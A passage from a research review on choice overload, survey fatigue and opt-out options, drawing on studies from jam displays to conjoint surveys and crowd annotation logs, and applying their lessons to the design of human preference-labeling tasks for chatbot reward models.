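Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman published a critical comment in the same issue of the journal, objecting that an average is uninformative when the effect changes direction from one group to another. In one of Chernev's own studies of chocolates, for example, the effect was −0.36 for people who had first described their ideal chocolate and 0.72 for people who had not. The midpoint, 0.18, describes neither group. The critics also thought it was a mistake to look for conditions sufficient to produce overload, and argued that a mean of zero does not contradict the choice overload hypothesis.

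Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011), in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, answered the first objection by rerunning the analysis. Without the conditions that involved prior preferences, expertise or time pressure, the mean was 0.04 across 56 conditions. When they also left out their own experiments, it rose to 0.14 across 37 conditions, with a confidence interval that still included zero. They added that they had originally excluded the disputed conditions and put them back at the request of the journal's reviewers, one of whom had co-written the critical comment.

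The reply succeeds against one claim, that overload reliably occurs in people without established preferences. Participants in 58 of the 63 conditions had no strong preferences or expertise, and most of those conditions did not show overload. Scheibehenne and colleagues are also right that a hypothesis becomes untestable if its defenders can always add another precondition after a null result. But the critics' main point still holds. Someone designing a labeling screen needs to know what happens when a tired reader compares long, similar answers, and they can't learn that from an average over studies of jams and dating profiles.

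The critics later produced their own meta-analysis. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analyzed 99 observations from 7,202 participants and identified four factors that govern whether a large set does harm:

- Decision task difficulty covers the circumstances of the choice, such as a time limit.
- Choice set complexity covers the options themselves. A set is complex if the options are hard to compare and none is clearly best.
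- Preference uncertainty is high when people don't know what they want or are unfamiliar with the options.
- Decision goal separates people who intend to choose something from people who are just browsing.

The two meta-analyses are easier to reconcile if satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls. Suppose the peak is at 15 options and the curve is symmetrical. People will then be equally satisfied with 6 options and with 24, so an experiment comparing the two will find no difference. If time pressure moves the peak down to 8, the same comparison will show overload. If familiarity moves it up to 25, people will be more satisfied with the larger set. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, worked out what pattern of conflicting results such a moving peak would produce. They argue that no steadily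 rising or falling relationship could produce this pattern, and they report finding it in the published experiments.

This would also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues could not fit a single curve to all the data, since pooling experiments with different peaks obscures those peaks. However, the argument is indirect, because each experiment it draws on compared only two set sizes, so none showed a peak.

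### Why the usual comparison misses overload

The economists Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2026) offer a different explanation for the null results in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*. In many experiments, people can take a default, such as leaving without jam. Researchers infer overload if more people take the default when offered the large set than when offered the small one. Dean and colleagues argue that this standard is far too demanding, because without overload the default should become much less popular as options are added.

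They illustrate this with the jam study. When the table held 6 jams, 12% of passing shoppers bought one and 88% did not. Suppose every shopper has the same small chance of liking each jam enough to buy it, about 2%, independently of the others. A table of 24 jams is then like four tables of 6, and the chance of finding nothing at any of them is 0.88⁴, or 60%, so 40% of shoppers should buy. The usual test detects overload only if the figure drops below 12%. If 20% bought, researchers would conclude that the larger set had helped, even though only half the expected number of shoppers had bought.

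The expected figure depends heavily on the independence assumption, as Dean and colleagues acknowledge. If the same 12% of shoppers like every jam and everyone else dislikes jam, the expected figure for 24 jams is still 12%. The original jam study showed overload even by the demanding test, since only 1.7% of passing shoppers bought from the large set. The argument therefore doesn't weaken that result, but it does show that many of the experiments that reported no overload could have missed a milder form of it.

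Which options go into the small set can also hide overload. Dean and colleagues imagine 24 jams. Twenty-three are gooseberry, which 10% of people like, and one is strawberry, which everybody likes. Without overload, everyone would buy from the full set. If the small set leaves out strawberry, only 10% would buy from it, so overload would have to drive away more than 90% of the full set's buyers before fewer people bought from the full set than from the small one.

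Their remedy is to collect choices from many small subsets of the same large set and check the results against two standards. The weaker one, monotonicity, requires that adding options never makes people more likely to take the default. Someone who prefers strawberry jam to no jam should still do so when gooseberry is also offered. The default's share of choices in the full set must therefore be no higher than its lowest share in any subset.

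The stronger standard is the random utility model. It assumes that each person has their own fixed ranking of all the options, including the default, and always takes the highest-ranked one available. Suppose that 20% of people choose option *a* when the only alternative is the default, and that the same is true of *b* and *c*. Suppose also that when any two of the three are available, 40% choose one of them. Then nobody can prefer more than one of the three to the default, because any overlap would bring the 40% down. With all three available, at least 60% must choose one of them, leaving at most 40% for the default. Monotonicity alone would allow the default up to 60%, so a default share of 50% would count as overload only under the stronger standard.

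Few experiments can be reanalyzed like this. Dean and colleagues found 32 earlier studies that used default choices to measure overload. In 20 of them, people chose from only one small set. The other 12 had several small sets but few choices from each, so their researchers compared the large set with the average of the small ones.

### An experiment with sums written in words

Dean and colleagues then ran their own experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 1,832 crowd workers who had passed a comprehension quiz. On each screen, a worker could keep a default of seven points or switch to another option. The other options were sums written out in words, such as "nine minus eight plus two plus four". Of the 12 sums, two were worth more than seven points (eight and ten), one was worth exactly seven, and nine were worth less. Each point was worth 50 cents.

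The default was easy to choose because it appeared at the top of the screen, already selected, as a single number that needed no arithmetic. Each worker saw the full set of 13 options once and nine small sets drawn at random from a pool of 78. Each small set contained the default and one or two sums. One of the worker's ten answers, picked at random, determined the bonus.

Dean and colleagues found strong evidence of choice overload, even though workers kept the default 22% of the time in the full set and 71% of the time, on average, in the small sets. By the usual comparison of these rates, the full set looks far better.

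There is no contradiction, because in most of the small sets the default was the right answer. Only 23 of the 78 contained a sum worth more than seven points. Grouping the published counts by whether a better sum was available makes this clear:

| Options offered beside the default | Times shown | Default kept |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sums, none better than the default (55 sets) | 11,650 | 94% |
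| One or two sums, at least one better (23 sets) | 4,838 | 15% |
| The two better sums and nothing else (one of those 23) | 202 | 11% |
| All 12 sums | 1,832 | 22% |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison because both sets included the same two sums that were better than the default. The full set added ten sums that nobody had a reason to choose over the default. Adding them doubled the share of workers who passed up a better offer.

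Formal tests also rejected monotonicity, which requires the default's share in the full set to be no higher than in any small set. Several small sets had much lower shares, the lowest being 9% when the only alternative was the sum worth eight points. After a correction for 78 comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The tests rejected random utility as well. The best-fitting mix of fixed rankings would put the default's share in the full set below 10%, less than half of what Dean and colleagues observed.

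The random utility model also failed to fit the data when the researchers removed the full set from the analysis (p = 0.005), which they had not expected. This seems to be because workers kept the default more often when a second sum that was no better than the default was added. When the sum worth eight points was the only alternative, 9% of workers kept the default, compared with about 18% on average when a second sum of this kind appeared beside it. For the sum worth ten points, the figure rose from 10% to 15%. A model in which overload begins at three options, counting the default, fits the data well (p = 0.65), while one in which it affects only the full set does not.

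The finding about three options is less certain than the one about thirteen. When Dean and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first half of their participants, they could no longer reject the model with overload only in the full set (p = 0.25), but the violation of monotonicity in the full set remained clear.

In this experiment, Dean and colleagues use "overload" for any excess of default choices in larger sets, whatever the cause, so finding it doesn't show that workers felt overwhelmed. They suggest that workers may simply have limited their attention to save effort. The payoffs make this plausible. The best sum was worth three points, or $1.50, more than the default, but each screen had only a one-in-ten chance of counting. Someone who read all 12 sums could therefore expect to gain at most 15 cents, so keeping the seven-point default may have been sensible. The data are also consistent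 with a model in which people first eliminate some options by one rule and then choose among the rest by another.

The experiment also doesn't show how common overload is. Dean and colleagues chose a task they expected to produce it, to find out whether their tests would detect it. They found no overload when they applied the same tests to an experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, in which people chose from every subset of six lotteries. The default in that experiment was obviously worse than the lotteries, which may be why people did not fall back on it.

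### A re-test on different data

In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) applied the random utility test to choice overload data from Dean and colleagues and could not reject the model, which might look like a failed replication. The p-value was 0.108 with only default choices and 0.139 with all choices.

But these data come from a pilot with 25 options, while Dean and colleagues' published results come from the later experiment with 13. The pilot had 301 option sets, and testing its data with the best existing software takes up to 57 hours, which was a major reason Dean and colleagues moved to a smaller design. Chang and colleagues' main contribution is an algorithm that runs the test in 25 minutes, and their choice overload result is one of several demonstrations of its speed.

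The pilot therefore doesn't overturn the published finding or add to it. Failing to reject stable rankings also doesn't show that people have them. Chang and colleagues drew 1,000 random selections of 12 options plus the default from the pilot, leaving out the full set, and the median p-value was about 0.43. With all the options included, it fell to between 0.12 and 0.14. The evidence against stable rankings grew as they included more options, but it did not become strong.

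### Satisfaction with four to twenty-four mugs

An experiment needs more than two set sizes to show where a peak lies. Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, used six. They divided 240 students into groups of 40 and showed each group pictures of 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 ceramic mugs. The students imagined buying one, rated every mug, and sorted the mugs by preference. They then rated their agreement with four statements about the experience.

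Students who had more mugs to choose from agreed more strongly that there were too many options and that the decision was overwhelming and confusing. Satisfaction was highest with 12 mugs and significantly lower with both 4 and 24, so the students with 12 mugs were more satisfied than those with 4 even though they felt more overloaded.

The peak at 12 deserves some caution. Madadi Asl and colleagues measured satisfaction by agreement with the statement "If I were to buy one mug, I would have chosen my first priority", which seems closer to confidence in one's own ranking. Age may also account for some of the differences, since students aged 18 to 23 made up 30% of the group with 12 mugs and 72.5% of the groups with 4 and with 20. The mathematical model, which treats satisfaction as the distance between a person's preferences and complete indifference, does predict a peak, but it assumes that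 people can properly evaluate only a certain number of options. Madadi Asl and colleagues don't expect that number to be the same for every task.

### From buying jam to judging answers

Most of these experiments used more options than labelers usually see. Even their small sets had 7 options on average, whereas a labeler usually sees 2 answers and, in the InstructGPT project, saw between 4 and 9. A comparison of 6 jams with 24 is therefore weak evidence for what happens when labelers move from 2 answers to 4. The experiment with sums is more relevant, because the problems seemed to begin at 3 options.

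The complexity of the option set is the most concerning of Chernev and colleagues' four factors. Chatbot answers can be long, and a labeler may have to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness. Answers from the same chatbot also tend to be similar, so often none stands out. Such answers are like the pencils with six attributes, while one-line answers are more like the pencils with one.

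Labelers can face time pressure even if nobody sets a timer. A labeler who is paid per query earns less by reading slowly, and each answer added to a query takes more time to read carefully, so hourly earnings fall unless the pay per query rises. Some labeling jobs may also require a written reason for each choice. In the charity experiment, people who expected to justify themselves tended to avoid choosing. A labeler who has to choose might pick the answer that is easiest to defend, such as the one with the most facts, though no experiment here tested that.

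Labelers should often be less uncertain about their preferences than shoppers are. A labeler with clear written rules resembles the people in Chernev's experiment who had described their ideal chocolate beforehand, and those people did better with more options. Labelers are less protected from choice overload when the rules are vague, when they are new, or when the query asks which of several poems is most moving.

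The decision goal is harder to apply and supports no firm prediction about labelers. A labeler must commit to an answer, as a buyer does, and Zhang and Xu reason that browsing reduces both the benefits and the costs of a large set. But for the same factor, Dean and colleagues list a lack of real commitment to buying among the things that can increase overload.

A more basic difference is that shoppers, unlike labelers, keep what they choose. Shoppers' satisfaction rises at first because a larger set gives them a better chance of finding a mug they love. When a labeler is shown more answers, the developer gets more comparisons, but the labeler just has more to read. Labelers' satisfaction may therefore not rise at all as sets grow, and the set size they like best could be two. It would be a mistake to design a labeling screen around the peak at 12 mugs. Labelers also have less cause for regret,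 one of the proposed reasons why shoppers are unhappy with large sets, because they don't keep the answer they picked.

Many of these experiments measured overload by counting the people who left without choosing, and many others by asking participants how satisfied they were. Neither measure would detect an overloaded labeler who stays and chooses carelessly.

The workers in the experiment with sums come closest to labelers, since they were crowd workers doing a task with correct answers. But they earned more by choosing well, while a labeler on a flat rate earns the same for a careless choice as for a careful one, at least until somebody checks. The experiment may therefore understate the problem, because such a labeler has less reason to read every option. It may also overstate the problem in another way, because few labeling screens offer a preselected answer that needs no reading and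 is usually correct.

A developer could use the same design to test labelers. Some labelers would see only two answers, whose order experts agree on, and others would see the same two with two or seven clearly worse answers added. The developer would then compare how often each group ranked the better of the two first. Because the top two answers would be the same for every group, the gap in quality between them would stay the same as the set grew.

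## Survey experiments on long runs of choices and on opt-out options

Most experiments on jams, chocolates and mugs asked each person for a single choice, so they can't show what happens to judgement over a long session. Stated-choice surveys are more useful here because each respondent makes a series of choices between described alternatives. A commuter might choose between a 40-minute drive with no toll and a 25-minute drive with a $3 toll, and then face seven more pairs with other times and tolls. Economists call such a survey a discrete choice experiment, while political scientists usually call it a conjoint experiment. *Discrete choice experiments* (Reynolds, Popova and colleagues, 2025) describes its basic purpose as inferring how much each attribute of an option affects people's evaluation of that option.

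The method closely resembles preference labeling. Researchers usually analyze the choices with a logit model, which for two alternatives has the same form as Bradley–Terry. The model scores each alternative by adding up points for its attributes, for example subtracting a set number for each minute it takes and each dollar it costs. Researchers estimate these weights from the choices, much as a developer trains a reward model. Like labelers, respondents answer the same form of question repeatedly, often online and for a small payment. But they judge short lists of facts instead of long texts, choose according to their own tastes, and usually stop after 5 to 20 questions.

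### Measuring fatigue by position

The logit model includes a number called the scale, which corresponds to β. To look for fatigue, researchers fit one set of weights to all the answers but let the scale differ by position in the sequence. They fix it at 1 for an early question. If it is then estimated at 0.5 for the twelfth, the same gap in scores had half as much influence on the twelfth answer as on the early one.

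Researchers can't separate β from the gap in quality using choices alone, but described attributes partly solve this problem. A researcher who knows that the twelfth question traded 15 minutes against $3 can compare it with early questions that posed similar trades. The absolute size of β remains unknown, but the researcher can estimate how it changed, as long as people value time and money the same way throughout and the questions are in random order.

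A lower scale shows only that the model predicts the choices less well. This happens when respondents get bored or tired, but also when they start choosing based on something the model leaves out.

### The early warning

The best-known warning about long surveys comes from two transport consultants, Bradley and Daly, in their 1992 conference paper *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*. Later researchers usually cite the 1994 journal version, *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*. Bradley and Daly reanalyzed interviews in which 234 travelers in the Netherlands chose between pairs of train services that differed in fare, journey time, number of transfers and comfort. Nearly all the travelers answered 10 to 16 questions.

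The first question was a warm-up with an obvious answer, so Bradley and Daly set the scale to 1 at the second. The scale fell to 0.74 at the fifth question, 0.62 at the eleventh, 0.37 at the twelfth, and 0.24 from the fifteenth onward. If travelers picked the better of two trains 90% of the time at the second question, they would pick it 63% of the time at the fifteenth. Bradley and Daly advised against asking for more than about ten choices in one experiment.

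The extra noise had little effect on the conclusions. The researchers estimated the value of an hour's travel time at 11.60 guilders when they ignored fatigue and at 11.24 or 11.56 when they allowed for it, depending on the model. They thought random ordering might explain this, since fatigue would then affect all kinds of pairs alike.

The decline is very steep for an interview of about fifteen short questions, and the interview software may have contributed to it. The software drew pairs from nine train services and stopped when it could infer the traveler's full ranking. Nine services make 36 pairs, so to finish in about 13 questions it presumably skipped pairs whose order it could already infer. The remaining pairs would tend to be close calls for that traveler, and the travelers still answering at the fifteenth question would tend to be those whose rankings were hardest to settle. Both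 effects would lower the scale even without fatigue.

Bradley and Daly checked their method with simulated travelers who never tired, and the decline disappeared. But the simulated travelers answered the pairs from the real interviews, so the check couldn't reproduce any link between a traveler's earlier answers and the difficulty of the later pairs.

The same paper gives developers who collect rankings a reason to be wary of the lower ranks. About 300 bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine descriptions of a bus service in each of three experiments. Bradley and Daly analyzed each ranking as a series of choices, as in the Plackett–Luce model. The scale, which is lower when choices are noisier, fell from a normalized 1 for the first choice to between 0.19 and 0.24 for the eighth. They recommended using only the first three or four ranks.

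The usual calculation of how much information a ranking gives assumes the same β at every step. At a scale of 0.24, a choice between two nearly equal options gives about 6% as much information as it would at a scale of 1. If labelers order their worst answers as loosely as the commuters did, a ranking of nine answers gives much less information than the 12.3 independent comparisons given by the formula. The commuters may have cared less about which bad bus service was worse. Fatigue need not be the cause, since they could place their cards in any order.

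### "Not bored yet"

The warning shaped survey practice for nearly twenty years, although it rested on one dataset. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, looked for the same decline in five transport surveys from four countries. Daly had co-written the original warning. All five surveys randomized the order of the questions, which Hess and colleagues suspected many earlier researchers had not done.

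The results from four of the surveys, with the scale set to 1 at the first choice, were as follows:

| Survey | Respondents | Choices each | Scale at the last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll lanes, first sample | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll lanes, second sample | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll lanes, third sample | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 |
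| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 |
| Sydney motorway, commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 |
| Sydney motorway, non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 |

The fifth survey, in which 304 commuters in another Australian city made 16 choices each, also showed no sign of fatigue. Allowing the scale to vary barely changed the estimated value of time in any of the surveys.

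Among the Danish non-commuters, an apparent exception, scale fell from 1 to 0.35 between the first choice and the second and then partly recovered, which is an odd pattern for fatigue. Hess and colleagues traced it to the first question, where an unusually large share of people chose the alternative on the left. This made their choices easy to predict, so the model estimated a high scale. A model that allowed for position would also estimate a high β for a labeler who always picks the left-hand answer, so a high β doesn't prove that a labeler read carefully.

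The samples differ in how large a decline they can rule out. In the third Atlanta sample, the margin of error around 1.23 is about 0.14, so a decline over eight choices is very unlikely. For the Danish commuters, the margin is about 1.5, so even a severe decline could have gone unnoticed. The Sydney samples are small but precise enough to rule out anything like the fall to 0.24 that Bradley and Daly reported.

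Hess and colleagues suggest that travelers in the original study may have become bored because the same few train services kept reappearing. The same problem could affect labelers who compare many answers to one prompt.

The wider literature is mixed. Most of the studies that Hess and colleagues reviewed found either no fatigue or some learning. One team found that the last of 16 answers was the most reliable, while another found that quality declined in online surveys but not in mailed ones. Among the newer counterexamples, *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* reports that random error grew toward the end of a survey in which people compared states of health, and attributes the increase to fatigue. These comparisons were probably more demanding than choosing a toll lane because people had to imagine living with an illness.

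### Thirty choices in a row

Political scientists have tested longer sequences of choices. In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues examined how many attributes an alternative can have before respondents satisfice too much. In companion experiments on the number of choices, the same team asked each respondent to choose between two imaginary candidates for US president 30 times. A typical conjoint survey has 5 to 10 such tasks, according to *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022).

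The team recruited 4,921 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, for $1.25 each, and another 1,613 through a commercial survey company. Depending on the respondent, the candidates had between 4 and 20 attributes, which always included education and party. The team reasoned that people who satisfice pay less attention to the candidates, so the attributes should predict their choices less well. They therefore tracked how far a change in education or party shifted a candidate's chance of being chosen, and how much of the variation in choices the two attributes explained together (R²). Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the results were:

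| | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 30th choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of education (percentage points) | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Effect of party (percentage points) | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| R² | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.075 |

Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second. The differences between the second and the thirtieth were small enough to be due to chance, and the other sample showed the same pattern. The team concluded that satisficing need not limit the number of tasks, at least up to 30.

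This is good evidence that respondents did not start choosing at random, but weaker evidence that they kept reading everything. Respondents who stopped reading the table and voted by party would keep the effect of party high. This can't fully explain the results, because the effects of education, age, military service and policy positions also held up. Still, a test for fatigue should look for narrowing attention as well as random choices. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* proposes a fatigue test with a statistic designed for the case where respondents consider fewer and fewer factors as they go on.

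The team also expected fatigue to appear sooner with less experienced respondents or with harder subjects, such as complex policy proposals. Presidential candidates are familiar, and a table of their attributes is quick to scan. Checking two long answers about tax law, as a labeler might, is more like judging policy proposals.

### Steady answers can still be unreliable

Errors may be common from the start even if they don't increase over a long run of choices. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published conjoint studies with new respondents. After five questions, they asked the first one again with the positions of the two alternatives swapped. On average, respondents chose the same alternative only 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

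Clayton and colleagues convert this agreement rate into an error rate. Suppose each answer has a probability τ of misstating the person's real preference, and the errors are independent. Two answers then agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

For an agreement rate of 75%, τ is about 15%. Fatigue can hardly be the main reason, since the repeated question was only the sixth. Respondents then answered a second set of six questions, and including that set did not materially change the results.

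Clayton and colleagues also tested whether features of the questions, such as long descriptions or very similar alternatives, made answers less reliable. They found no consistent effect in realistic surveys. This is surprising because the Bradley–Terry model predicts more errors on close pairs. The result fits better with the model in which people are equally likely to err on every query. But the researchers measured similarity from the descriptions, while respondents differ in which attributes they care about. Two housing plans that look alike to a researcher may seem very different to someone who cares only about the number of units.

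Repeating a query takes little effort, and none of the 9,472 respondents across all the surveys reported noticing an identical question. To measure fatigue this way, a developer would repeat some queries within the first stretch of a session and others within the last, then compare the two agreement rates. Comparing a labeler's first and last answers to the same query isn't enough, because a disagreement doesn't show which answer was careless. The check also misses some consistent shortcuts, since a person who always picks the longer answer will agree with themselves every time.

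### Learning that hides fatigue

People learn how the questions work and what they want as they take a survey. If practice raises the scale by 30% over a session and fatigue lowers it by 25%, the scale ends at 1.3 × 0.75, or about 0.98, of its starting value, and the researcher sees almost no change.

Some of the studies that Hess and colleagues reviewed show learning first and fatigue afterwards. In one survey about travel routes, answers became more consistent over the first nine questions and then less consistent. In another survey, the decline began after six questions. Consistency also rose and then fell in an experiment with 96 questions. A survey that ends at the eighth question could therefore record only the improvement.

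Averages can also hide differences between people. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) analyzed interviews with 624 adults in Ireland and Northern Ireland. Each made 16 choices about which endangered fish in a lake to protect, and at what cost in taxes. The researchers compared the first eight choices and the last four with the four in between, and used a statistical model to sort respondents by how their answers changed.

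About two thirds of respondents were steady throughout. Most of the others changed twice, once between the early and middle choices and again between the middle and late ones, which Campbell and colleagues interpret as learning followed by fatigue. If only a third of labelers tire in this way, the average decline will look mild, and a developer who shortens everyone's shift will lose a lot of good work from the other two thirds.

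Among people whose preferences shifted, the estimated weight on cost was about 40 times as large in the early phase as in the middle phase, and about 60 times as large in the late phase as in the middle. This suggests that they were following a simple rule, such as keeping costs low, more than answering at random. If labelers tire in the same way, their late answers might become more predictable but depend on something like length or formatting, which would be worse for a reward model than noise.

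Response times don't show whether people are learning or tiring. *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states* reports that, across several versions of a 13-question survey, the median time was 72 to 120 seconds for the first question, 13 to 21 for the second, and 10 to 15 for the last. Much of the early drop in time must come from not having to work out the layout again, but people may also have read less carefully. Less careful reading would fit the drop in R² after the first choice between presidential candidates.

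Changes in preferences during a survey are just as hard to interpret. *Balancing the rota*, a 2026 survey, asked nurses to make 12 choices about shift patterns. Their dislike of losing whole weekends grew stronger over the sequence, while their views on night work and pay stayed fairly stable. The researchers could not tell whether the nurses had become clearer about their preferences, grown tired, or started answering strategically.

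Researchers can improve the comparison by asking the same questions early and late. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* describes a survey of Finnish carers with two identical sequences of four tasks. If answers are less consistent in the second sequence, the drop can't be due to different questions. But this design measures only the net effect of learning and fatigue. A rest before the second sequence would help to separate them, since people should lose some of their fatigue while keeping most of what they have learned.

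### How many questions are too many

Reynolds and colleagues report that the maximum length of a choice survey remains controversial. They cite some evidence that random error and dropout increase as the number of questions approaches 20 or more. They also suggest a training set because the first few answers may be noisy. The surveys in a recent meta-analysis of choice experiments on tobacco control had 4 to 24 questions, averaging about 10.

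None of these numbers should be used as a limit for labelers. At the speeds in the health survey, 13 questions take roughly three to five minutes, so even a long choice survey covers only the beginning of a labeling shift. Given these results, people comparing short, familiar descriptions are unlikely to wear out within fifteen questions, but the surveys don't show what happens at the two-hundredth query or when each query takes five minutes to read.

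The methods used in these survey experiments apply to human labeling better than their numerical results do. A developer can randomize the order of queries, estimate the scale separately for each position in the sequence, and treat each labeler's first few answers as practice. The last step is easy to neglect. If a developer tries to avoid fatigue by hiring many people to label ten queries each, a large share of the data will come from people who are still learning the task.

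### Patients who could decline

The surveys described so far mostly treated every answer as a choice, but many stated-choice surveys include an opt-out, such as "neither". According to standard economic theory, people opt out when they like none of the alternatives enough. If that is right, forcing a choice makes people pick something they would refuse in real life, and they may pick at random or take the alternative that looks safest.

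Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, surveyed 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes about programs to improve diet and exercise. The programs differed in their menu plan, exercise plan, type of consultation, expected weight loss and cost. Each patient answered nine questions that offered two programs and a "none" option, and the same nine questions without "none". The questions with "none" came first for some patients and second for others.

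When patients could decline, they did so in about 46% of their choices. Just over a fifth of them always declined (21.4% in the paper's abstract, 21.6% in its results), and 22.8% never did.

Veldwijk and colleagues suspected that patients sometimes opted out to avoid a difficult choice, because opting out was more common among patients with less education and among those who were offered the opt-out in the first half of the survey, before they had practiced on forced choices.

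The difference by education could also reflect income, since the programs cost between €75 and €225 a year and patients with less education may have had less money. The effect of order is harder to explain by dislike of the programs, which were the same in both halves. Veldwijk and colleagues interpret it as learning, because practice makes the trade-offs easier. But patients who had just chosen a program nine times may also have repeated their earlier answers instead of reconsidering. In either case, opt-outs were less common in the second half, whereas we would expect them to be more common if patients were using "none" to get through the last questions quickly.

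The opt-out changed some conclusions but not the overall order of importance, with cost first and weight loss second in both versions. The clearest difference was in the exercise plan. Veldwijk and colleagues estimated that patients would pay €44 a year for a general plan instead of a flexible one that they mostly designed themselves when the choice was forced, and €19 when they could opt out. The estimates for individual consultations instead of groups of ten were €114 with forced choices and €134 with an opt-out, and those for ten kilograms of extra weight loss were €77 and €98, but these two differences could have been due to chance.

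Each amount is the weight on an attribute divided by the weight on cost. A general increase in noise would affect both weights and leave their ratio unchanged, so the change in the exercise figure suggests that the opt-out removed some kinds of choices more than others. Dropping skipped queries biases a reward model under the same condition.

Patients seem to have been fairly consistent when they did choose. They gave matching answers to 93% of the repeated questions, though Veldwijk and colleagues counted every opt-out as a match. Without the opt-outs, the figure is about 87%.

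### Do "no opinion" buttons remove empty answers?

Opinion researchers have argued about a similar option, the "no opinion" or "don't know" button. The title of a 2002 article by Jon Krosnick and colleagues gives both sides of the argument: "non-attitude reduction or an invitation to satisfice". A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but picks a response because the interviewer expects one. On the first view, the button removes these answers and leaves cleaner data. On the second, it gives people who have a view, or could form one with a little thought, an easy way to avoid the work.

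These views predict different answers when the button is missing. If the people who would have pressed it have no opinion, their forced answers should be close to random, but if they were only saving effort, those answers should still contain information.

Veldwijk and colleagues had the same patients make choices both with and without an opt-out. They repeated their analysis without the patients who always opted out and found no notable differences, even in the forced choices. If those patients, about a fifth of the sample, had made their forced choices at random, they would have shrunk the estimated weights by about a fifth, and removing them should have made the weights noticeably larger. This suggests that many of them still had real preferences between the programs. But Veldwijk and colleagues don't report the figures, and a uniform change in the weights is easy to overlook when the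 main results are ratios.

These patients had preferences, but that doesn't mean they opted out from laziness. Before the choice questions, 53.6% of all patients had said that they would probably or certainly not join a lifestyle program, whatever it offered. Someone who wants neither program can still know which one is worse. Likewise, a labeler who dislikes two chatbot answers can still know which is worse, so a "neither" button that ends the query would lose a useful comparison.

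### Telling the reasons apart

A labeler may decline because every option is bad, because the options are about equally good, because there is too much to take in, or because it is late in the day. The raw number of opt-outs is the same in each case. Researchers can tell the reasons apart only by changing something about the query and seeing whether the opt-outs change with it:

| Reason for declining | If the labeler must choose, and sees the query again | What should change the number of opt-outs |
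|---|---|---|
| Dislikes every option | Usually picks the same option | Adding an acceptable option |
| Sees no difference | Picks the same option about half the time | Widening the gap in quality |
| Is overloaded | Agrees more often if the query is simplified | Removing poor options or needless text |
| Is tired | Agrees less often late in the session | Moving the query earlier |

Veldwijk and colleagues recommend a dual-response design, in which respondents first make a forced choice and then say whether they would rather have opted out. This works well when a labeler dislikes both answers. The labeler would pick the better one and then say whether it is good enough to show to a user, so the developer keeps the comparison and also learns when both answers are poor. The design also removes the reward for opting out early, because the labeler has to choose first. But a labeler who sees no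 difference still has to pick one, and an overloaded labeler may pick carelessly.

Reynolds and colleagues suggest measuring indifference with a "no difference" option, either beside the alternatives or in a follow-up question. Researchers can then run the analysis with and without those answers, and check whether they are more common for particular people or items. For labelers, the equivalent is a tie button, which should be separate from the "both are bad" button.

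Identifying overload requires an experiment, because opt-outs caused by overload can look the same as opt-outs caused by close pairs. Veldwijk and colleagues cite earlier work by Ravi Dhar and others in which people opted out more when there were many alternatives, and also when the alternatives were similarly attractive. A researcher therefore has to keep the best options the same, as in a test of accuracy, and count opt-outs while adding poor options or longer descriptions. If opt-outs rise, neither dislike of the options nor indifference between them can explain the increase, since the labeler could still choose the same good option.

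Veldwijk and colleagues also recommend asking people afterwards why they opted out. This is worth doing with a sample of skipped queries, though labelers whose pay depends on looking diligent may be reluctant to admit that they skipped a query to avoid the effort of reading it.

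## Field records of people who judge for hours or months

Even a survey of thirty choices is short compared with a labeling job. Labeling software usually records who gave each answer and when, and medical helplines keep similar logs of nurses' decisions, so researchers can follow the same people through whole shifts and sometimes for months. But the researchers don't control the conditions. Workers may rest or quit when they like, and the work that arrives in the evening may differ from the morning's.

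### Nine million annotations

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analyzed about nine million annotations by crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some workers wrote short descriptions of parts of a photograph, some wrote questions and answers about photographs, and some checked whether other people's questions and answers were correct. Workers earned about $6 an hour. A few people did most of the work, and the busiest 1% of the description writers averaged about 45 eight-hour days of work each.

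The researchers focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours. They measured accuracy in the two writing jobs as the share of a worker's output that other workers voted correct, and for the checkers as how often they sided with the majority.

| Job | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Share of all workers on the job | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
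|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 25% | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 6% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 5% | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by only about three points on average. The checkers also sped up from 4.5 seconds per item to 3.4, without becoming less accurate.

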